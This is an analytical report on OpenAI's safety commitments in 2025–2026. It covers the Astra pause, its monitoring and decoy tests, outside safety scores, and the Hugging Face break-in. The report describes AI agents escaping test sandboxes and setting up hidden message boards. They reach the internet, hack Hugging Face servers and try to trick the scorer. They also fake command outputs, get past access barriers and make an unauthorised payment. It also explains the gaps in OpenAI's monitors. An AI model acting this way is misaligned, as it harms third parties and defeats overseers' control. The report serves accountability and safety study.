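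The 91.5% also means that about one jailbreak in twelve still worked on the model alone, so OpenAI relies on its other protections too. Four private red-teaming companies tested the model with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them.

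OpenAI tested for the second danger with decoy targets, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted the decoys in the software that ran the test. A model could try to solve its assigned problem or cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem without cheating 1.3% of the time.

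OpenAI ran this test at maximum reasoning effort with the cyber safeguards off. It says it did not train Astra on similar decoys, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. That makes the zero more impressive, since the model had to apply its training to a new situation. But the test covered only two planted services. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show the model would be reliable elsewhere.

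In another test, OpenAI gave each model an office task and had it run into a barrier, such as an error denying access. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of cases. Astra did so less often, but still in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and some of OpenAI's other controls would plausibly have stopped the attempts.

### Watching the model at work

OpenAI's other main protection is monitoring. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It also covers every use of Astra with tools.

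The system's small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

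An hour is short compared with the 12 hours Astra had for the operating system, but it is long enough for Astra to use an exploit it has already built. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output, as opposed to the computing used to train it. The added compute is substantial, though much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing budget.

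OpenAI uses a similar monitor for customers, but it has some gaps. It runs alongside the model instead of approving each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Some requests from software developers can trigger an alert but can't be paused automatically, because OpenAI can't link them into one conversation.

OpenAI also kept Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from most users. It gave them first to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate an exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. This is good evidence that the restrictions have a real effect, but it also shows how much legitimate security professionals lose without that access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported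 that OpenAI acknowledged this drawback, and that its monitors might also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Does a partial pause count as a halt?

The plainest reading of "halt further development" is that OpenAI must stop developing the model altogether, but on 18 August it was still running Astra training and tests that met its new requirements.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that the rule applies only until it has specified a Critical standard. After that, work that already meets the standard can continue while other work waits. This also makes practical sense, because a company can't test whether a model obeys its restrictions without running it, and would struggle to find out how to make a dangerous model safe if it stopped all work on it.

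The reply holds only if OpenAI finished the standard before work on Astra continued. On 7 August it referred to "strengthened security control requirements", which suggests it had at least a working version. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks since the break-in. It is unclear when it finished defining them. If it was still defining them after 7 August, some Astra work probably continued without the standard that the rule requires.

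The framework also calls for additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will become Critical, so it would not help much to argue that the rule applied only once OpenAI had confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI had not waited for certainty at the High level, so it would be odd to wait for it at the more dangerous Critical level.

OpenAI's conduct therefore fits a sensible reading of the rule, but not the most literal one. It stopped the work it considered least secure and continued the rest under tighter controls. A reader in 2025 would probably have expected "halt" to mean more than that.

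### Did OpenAI specify a Critical standard?

The framework has an appendix for High models with a long list of security controls and examples of how OpenAI could measure its safeguards. It has no equivalent for Critical models.

OpenAI filled part of that gap in its announcements. Some of the new requirements are fairly specific, such as the rule that breaking into one research system must not be enough to give a model unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. The 30-minute limits on alerts are also precise enough for an auditor to check. On 1 September OpenAI added that its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for zero-day exploits against hardened critical systems, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

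But this list of measures and aims isn't quite a standard, because OpenAI hasn't published how often a safeguard may fail, what kinds of attackers its security must keep out, or who checks that it does. Stein-Perlman had found similar gaps across version 2 and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

The rule requires OpenAI to specify a standard, not to publish it. The company's internal Safeguards Report on Astra is more detailed than the public summary, so a fuller standard may exist. OpenAI probably satisfied the wording of the rule, but outsiders can't tell whether what it specified amounts to a Critical standard.

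### The update that did not come first

In April 2025, when it had no Critical models, OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that it expected to "further update" the framework before reaching that level. Version 2 was still in force almost 16 months later, when OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI linked to the same version when it announced the confirmed rating on 1 September 2026.

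OpenAI missed this expectation, but had worded it as a forecast, so calling it a broken promise would be too strong. The framework also calls for a review at least once a year, but OpenAI could have done one privately and changed nothing.

The lapse still matters because the update was the natural place to set out what Critical safeguards should be. If OpenAI had written the standard in 2025, it would have done so before it had a finished product whose release depended on it. Instead, it decided how much protection was enough during the same few weeks it was preparing to sell the model.

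### Waiting for version 3

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect what future models could do. It said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. Its Frontier Governance Framework came out in May and explains how the company complies with new laws, so it is not the new version.

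The closest thing so far is a post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access, and automatically stops a job if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That improves on the August arrangements, but the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do.

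The November post addresses many of the topics that OpenAI said the rewrite would cover, but OpenAI presented it as an explanation of how it manages risk, not as a new set of rules. OpenAI set no deadline for the rewrite, so it hasn't broken its promise. But since late August the company has been training future versions of a Critical model under a framework that requires extra safeguards for such models without specifying them, and this will become harder to excuse the longer it continues.

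### The case for a costly promise kept

Companies often make promises about dangers that seem remote, then find reasons to drop those promises when the dangers arrive. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report.

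OpenAI had the same commercial reasons to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI announced no such change for Astra. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development because of safety concerns. According to Axios, the pause could be the first time any leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risks.

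There is also no public sign that the government ordered the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than the limited launch of GPT-5.6 two months earlier, which OpenAI arranged at the US government's request.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, according to Axios. She argued that companies should aim to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety requirements, however long the delay.

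### Late, short and self-assessed

The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish has objected that the pause came late, and there is considerable evidence for this. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and isolated its research systems only after its models had broken into another company. Some of that work was arguably due in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. If it had built these protections then, it might have needed a shorter pause in August, or none.

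The pause was also brief. Its best-known part lasted two weeks, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. Toner's point is a partial answer, because a short delay is fine if the safeguards are ready. But a month is very little time to build protections for a new level of risk, test them and let outsiders examine the results. British government testers did not have time to finish testing Astra.

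The most serious problem is that OpenAI judged its own safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership then decided the protections were sufficient for release. This followed the framework exactly, but nobody independent of the company had to agree. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

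OpenAI had also lost some of the people best placed to make that judgement. Axios reported that several senior safety figures had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who in 2025 had called for "near perfection" in biological safeguards. Freedman thought the pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but also that even more researchers would have left without it.

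### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI clearly made its promise before the event, publishing the rule on Critical models in April 2025, when it had no such models. Its record on completeness and timing is mixed. It strengthened its safeguards during development and before release, but it stopped only some of the work and never made the update it had expected to make first.

Outsiders can directly confirm that OpenAI issued the warning, restricted Astra's cyber abilities and published the test results. But the training pauses took place inside the company, and almost all the public evidence of their length and scope comes from OpenAI. A company that wanted credit for restraint could describe an ordinary engineering delay in the same terms. The detail in the announcements makes that unlikely but not impossible.

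The expense and delay were real but are hard to measure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that doesn't include the pauses. No one can calculate how long OpenAI delayed Astra, because it had never announced a release date.

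OpenAI would also have borne part of the burden without any promise. Its models had just escaped from a test, so it had to repair its systems, if only to protect itself and avoid lawsuits. What it gave up to keep the promise is better judged by the rating's effects: the paused Astra workloads, the later launch, the extra monitoring, and the customers who couldn't use the model's strongest abilities. That is still more than OpenAI is known to have given up for any earlier rating.

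## The shortfalls on the other side

The shortfalls in this section have no kept promise to offset them. They differ from lapses in promises OpenAI otherwise largely kept, such as the late system cards, and from disputes over how much it owed, such as the short testing time for o3 and the missing misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had pledged, and it compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into another company, and it was slow to reveal several other incidents. Only the pledge of computing power was clearly a written promise, and OpenAI probably broke it. In the other cases it had promised less than many people assumed.

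### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, managers routinely refused. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed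 to "keep elevating" its safety work.

The pledge was vague enough to leave OpenAI some defence. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. Only the last of these readings, the most generous to OpenAI, could excuse that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team before it could catch up in a later year.

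OpenAI could also argue that it pledged the computing power to a research effort, not to one team, and that it has until July 2027 to provide it. The amount is fixed at a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, so it has become easier to provide as OpenAI has grown. OpenAI may have used that much on similar research since then. But it would have to publish the figures to show this, and the repeated refusals suggest that its leaders didn't treat the pledge as binding.

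### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply version 1 of the Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the article's three anonymous sources said.

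An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. A Preparedness team representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do them.

In OpenAI's favour, the representative also said that the company's leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new results were alarming. The representative added that the team had rehearsed the tests and arranged for evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Besides the Preparedness tests, more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked on versions of the model from early March, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o.

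The fallback plan matters because it meant a bad result could have changed the release. But the Preparedness team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results, so the group was more likely to miss something.

OpenAI probably broke no written promise here. It tested GPT-4o before the launch, and neither the White House commitments nor version 1 set a minimum length for testing. The spokesperson said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, but gave no figure that anyone could check.

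### How the agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The break-in grew out of OpenAI's tests of how well its models can hack. In these tests, OpenAI runs many copies of a model as agents, each working on its own problem in an isolated computer environment called a sandbox. The agents in this case were not supposed to communicate with each other or use the internet, but they could download software through a service inside OpenAI's network.

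In May 2026, during training, an agent used this service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, creating an unplanned message board. By 26 May, some agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes three occasions on which its staff noticed part of the problem:

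- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board. They decided that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity had crashed the service, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed two days later.

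OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response didn't understand why the message board mattered. The agents built a new one on 8 July and found another way onto the internet. Two days later, an agent found 14 publicly visible login credentials for Hugging Face accounts online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used some of these credentials, along with previously unknown flaws, to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took private data and source code. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

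Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, while investigating an attack by its agents on its own research systems, and made this public on 21 July.

### What METR found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

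METR and Redwood found that the most common motive the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had at first said that the models broke in to steal the test's solutions. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem in the test without solving it, but they had read that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. Other agents wanted solutions to particular problems, or credentials that the group could share.

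The effort was pointless because OpenAI was using its own version of the scorer, which didn't check how an agent had found its answer (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their work. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked a command's output, though these trials were always easy to notice. The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some refused to take part in the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical".

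OpenAI's analysis suggests why so many agents went so far. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. The agents had large budgets for reasoning and rarely gave up. OpenAI also found that it had unintentionally rewarded some complex forms of cheating during earlier training.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to one week and to the agents' behaviour, so METR and Redwood didn't assess the company's safeguards or its response. The attack on OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July, after that week had ended. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and said that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions (as quoted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)).

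David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. However, the investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but the public still has mainly OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the agents.

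### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI's automated monitors already covered many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but the company admitted that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. It still makes the failure look worse, because it suggests OpenAI could have prevented the break-in with a kind of tool it already had.

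OpenAI had also turned off the protections against hacking that it uses in its products. That was reasonable, because the Preparedness Framework calls for testing models without refusals. But it left the sandbox and monitoring as the main protections, so both needed to be much stronger than usual.

### Did OpenAI break a written promise?

OpenAI did not say outright in any of its main public promises that its models would stay inside their test environments. The strongest arguments that it broke a promise rely on two rules in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.

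Several experts told Nolan in July that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must halt development. The agents had found unknown flaws and used them against a real company without human help. But one way of meeting the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the models qualified on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. The other way of meeting the definition, carrying out a new kind of attack given only a general goal, arguably fits better.

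OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it considered either model Critical. It halted development of the research model within days of discovering the break-in, stopping all training and use by 25 July. But if the model was already Critical, OpenAI should also have had strong safeguards in place while developing it, and it didn't.

The other rule, the one at issue with GPT-5.3-Codex, requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had also rated Sol High in cybersecurity, and it would struggle to claim that the agents lacked long-range autonomy when they had worked together for days.

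OpenAI's better defence rests on the word "deployment". It says only a few staff used the research model, and testing a model isn't the same as deploying it. But 1,200 agents are a lot, and the rule is meant to stop a model from escaping the company's control. The break-in was a serious safety failure and may also have broken this promise, but the wording is too vague to be sure.

### Disclosures that came late

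OpenAI kept two small promises about openness after the break-in. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said it would publish a technical report "in the coming weeks", and did so 36 days later. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. In early September OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting similar incidents, and by 17 September it had published the first six reports under that framework.

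OpenAI made the September promise only after Reuters revealed another incident. OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, to share ways of cheating on tests. They made more than 15,000 edits, and when the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, an agent directed the others to a backup.

Unnamed employees told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported that OpenAI said it chose not to disclose the incident because it resembled others the company had shared. That is a weak reason, because disclosing a second case would have shown the public that the problem was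 not confined to one test. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't given it. The payment happened on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover it until September and published the case in October.

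Few companies would volunteer such embarrassing material, and no US law required OpenAI to publish it. The reports include model outputs expressing doubt about whether the models had permission, which are useful to other researchers. But much of the delay occurred because OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, and better disclosure rules alone would not have fixed that.

In June an OpenAI agent accessed restricted files linked to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government almost three months later, on 10 September, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the warning to a public inbox. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate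 data and file names, but no patient records. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman about the delay and that three other government systems may also have been affected.

OpenAI came closest to a written promise on this on 28 July, when it said it would "continue to notify service owners directly" when its review found that models had used their accounts. The statement set no deadline and may not cover the Medicare case, so the delay probably did not break a promise, though it was a poor way to treat a government.

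### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He alleges that it misled the public about its safety practices, ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments properly. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a court to order changes at the company, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and fine it $2,500 for each one.

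No court has ruled on these allegations. The most relevant is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The undisclosed incidents could be minor, or duplicates of the published ones, but readers can't tell.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. The reply has some truth to it, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that Anthropic also found its models had breached real systems during tests. But it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public. The case could force OpenAI to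 produce internal records that METR and Redwood had no power to demand.

The table shows what OpenAI had promised in each area and whether it broke its word.

| Shortfall | Kind of promise | What OpenAI had promised | Broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment's computing power | Resources | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Probably |
| GPT-4o's one-week tests | Testing time | Tests before release, with no minimum length | Probably not |
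| Hugging Face break-in | Containment | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Possibly |
| German wiki incident | Notification | No clear promise to tell the public | No |
| Medicare portal breach | Notification | To notify service owners, with no deadline | Probably not |

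## Adding up the record: outside scores and ways of weighing

Outsiders who scored OpenAI's overall record have ranked it anywhere from first of 16 companies to seventh of 13. They disagree mainly because they reward different things, and most reward publishing information more than acting safely. Weighing OpenAI's kept promises against its shortfalls also gives different results depending on the method. A simple count favours the company, but OpenAI fails if it is judged by its weakest safeguard.

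### First of 16, or seventh of 13

OpenAI's best result is in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025. OpenAI met 25 of the study's 30 yes-or-no indicators (83.3%), ahead of Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%). The average was 53%. OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator, and the study's two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all the scores.

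The study used only companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, so reports about GPT-4o's rushed tests or the Superalignment team's missing computing power could not lower OpenAI's score. The researchers also gave a point for any step that fitted a commitment, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and they got it for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, regardless of how much testing followed.

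Even on these generous terms, OpenAI missed five indicators. The researchers found no public evidence that it had a programme for detecting insider threats or that it gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

Four months later OpenAI did much worse in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which shared two authors with the first study. The index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. OpenAI got 35 points and came seventh, below the average of 41. IBM came first with 95, although it had scored only 53.3% on the White House commitments.

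The two studies used similar methods, so the reversal comes mostly from differences in what they measured. The White House commitments cover safety tests, security and public reporting. About a third of the transparency indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, and OpenAI earned at most three of those 34 points. It did better on safety, earning 80% of the points for describing its model's protections and 60% for describing the model's risks. It was one of only four companies that tested a model's risks before release and published the results alongside the model.

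OpenAI's score was also 14 points lower than in 2024. Part of the drop reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But OpenAI also fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025 among the six companies the index has scored in every edition. The decline is a fair reason to criticize OpenAI's openness, but weak evidence that it broke its safety promises, because its main promises did not require it to publish its training data or computing use.

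### Grading conduct as well as disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring what companies do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in July 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included safety benchmarks, lawsuits over harm to users and the companies' treatment of whistleblowers. OpenAI came second with 2.28 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, behind Anthropic (2.66) and ahead of Google DeepMind (2.01). Its grade fell from a C+ the previous winter to a C, though it missed another C+ by only 0.02.

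| Area | OpenAI's grade |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | B- |
| Risk assessment | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C+ |
| Current harms | C |
| Governance and accountability | C |
| Existential safety | D+ |

OpenAI did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that category. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's testing covered the broadest range of risks. But the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely.

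OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company had explained how its outside tests related to internal use. The disclosure reveals a weakness, but the reviewers would have had less to criticise in a company that disclosed nothing.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights. Some of the evidence from outside testers also passes through OpenAI, which told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it has the "final say" on which of the testers' findings go into its system cards.

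One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Refusing to sign the statement is a policy disagreement, and OpenAI had never promised to sign it.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades leave out both the Hugging Face break-in in July, which was OpenAI's worst known containment failure, and the August pause on Astra, which was the most expensive promise the company kept.

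### The condition set by California's attorney general

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in autumn 2026, does cover those months. It grades OpenAI against its legal duties and the agreement that let it restructure in October 2025. The restructuring created a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

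Directors who sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company have to put the nonprofit's mission first while helping to run a business that seeks returns for its investors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) therefore required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, already served only on that board.

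OpenAI met the condition on 9 September 2026, almost seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at CAISI. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, including two bank executives who joined in July. The wording of the condition supports the criticism, because it calls for "at least one current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. On that reading, OpenAI should have taken an existing director off the company's board. Adding Christiano left the number of directors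 with a conflict unchanged. Even so, the *Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

Christiano's committee seat may matter more than the number of independent directors. Under the memorandum, the committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. He therefore shares a power that neither the Safety Advisory Group nor any outside tester has.

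The appointment is still weak evidence that OpenAI keeps voluntary promises, because a binding agreement with the state required it. It was also easy to check, since board membership is public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, lists another condition, that the company consider only its mission when it makes safety decisions. Outsiders can seldom find out whether it does.

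The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher on safety, concluding that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled its safety teams. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in OpenAI's 2025 tax filing no longer mentioned safety, but The Fletcher School at Tufts University pointed out that OpenAI still refers to safety when it discusses its mission on its website. The critics count Preparedness among the dissolved teams, but OpenAI says it still exists.

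The table compares the four assessments.

| What the assessors examined | Published | Companies | OpenAI's result | OpenAI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | August 2025 | 16 | 83.3% | 1st |
| Transparency | December 2025 | 13 | 35 of 100 | 7th |
| Safety practices and outcomes | July 2026 | 9 | 2.28 (C) | 2nd |
| Restructuring conditions and safety | Autumn 2026 | 1 | Minimum met on nonprofit control, poor on safety | – |

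The Hugging Face break-in shows why scores based on disclosure can mislead. OpenAI could have earned credit for describing its automated monitors, even though it had left them off during the tests involved. An assessor who reads only published documents can't detect such a gap until the company or someone else reveals it. Reports from the assessors now working inside OpenAI could give future scores a better basis.

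### The cases side by side

None of the outside assessments asks all four questions that we have put to each case.

| Case | Promised beforehand? | Done in full and on time? | Can outsiders confirm it? | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Yes, but no clear deadline until April 2025 | Mostly, with two late and one missing before that date | Publication yes, most results no | Low |
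| Safety Evaluations Hub | Only the updates | Unproven | Partly | Very low |
| Government testing | Yes | Yes for o1 and GPT-5.5, unclear for some other models | Often, through the agencies | Moderate |
| Independent testing | Yes, in loose terms | Probably, for most major releases | Usually, through the testers | Moderate |
| ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Misuse safeguards yes, security unknown | Partly | Limited |
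| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Misuse safeguards yes, security unknown, misalignment safeguards probably not | Unusually well | Moderate |
| Astra | Yes | Partly | Release and restrictions yes, training pauses no | Highest |

### Are the kept promises mostly the cheap ones?

The effort involved only partly explains which commitments OpenAI kept. It has published its system cards on time since it set itself a clear deadline, and they take little effort. But it hasn't shown that it kept the hub up to date, which would have taken even less. And it kept much of its promise on government testing, even though that took months of its engineers' time.

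Whether outsiders can see a safeguard explains more of the pattern. With ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI clearly had safeguards that customers would run into and outsiders could attack. The doubts are about security and monitoring inside the company. OpenAI may have kept more of its internal promises than outsiders can confirm, which could account for part of the difference. But the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and the break-in suggest that some of the difference is real.

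ChatGPT Agent is only a modest exception to the idea that OpenAI keeps only easy promises, because its precautionary rating put little burden on the company. Astra is a much clearer exception, since the pause and the extra monitoring were expensive and mostly out of public view, though the break-in had given OpenAI other reasons for them.

The ratings themselves look less exceptional. In 13 months OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra as more dangerous than it could prove, which made more work for the company each time. It has recognised possible dangers more consistently than it has completed the protections its framework then requires.

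### Four ways to weigh a mixed record

A worked example shows how much the overall verdict depends on the weighing rule. The first column of numbers gives a score from 0 to 10 for how fully OpenAI did each thing. The severity weight reflects how much harm a failure could cause. The recency weight applies only to promises that required OpenAI to give up scarce computing power or restrict a product, and is higher for later promises. **All the scores and weights are illustrative**, and a reader who disagrees can substitute others.

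| Item | How fully OpenAI did it | Severity weight | Recency weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | 8 | 1 | – |
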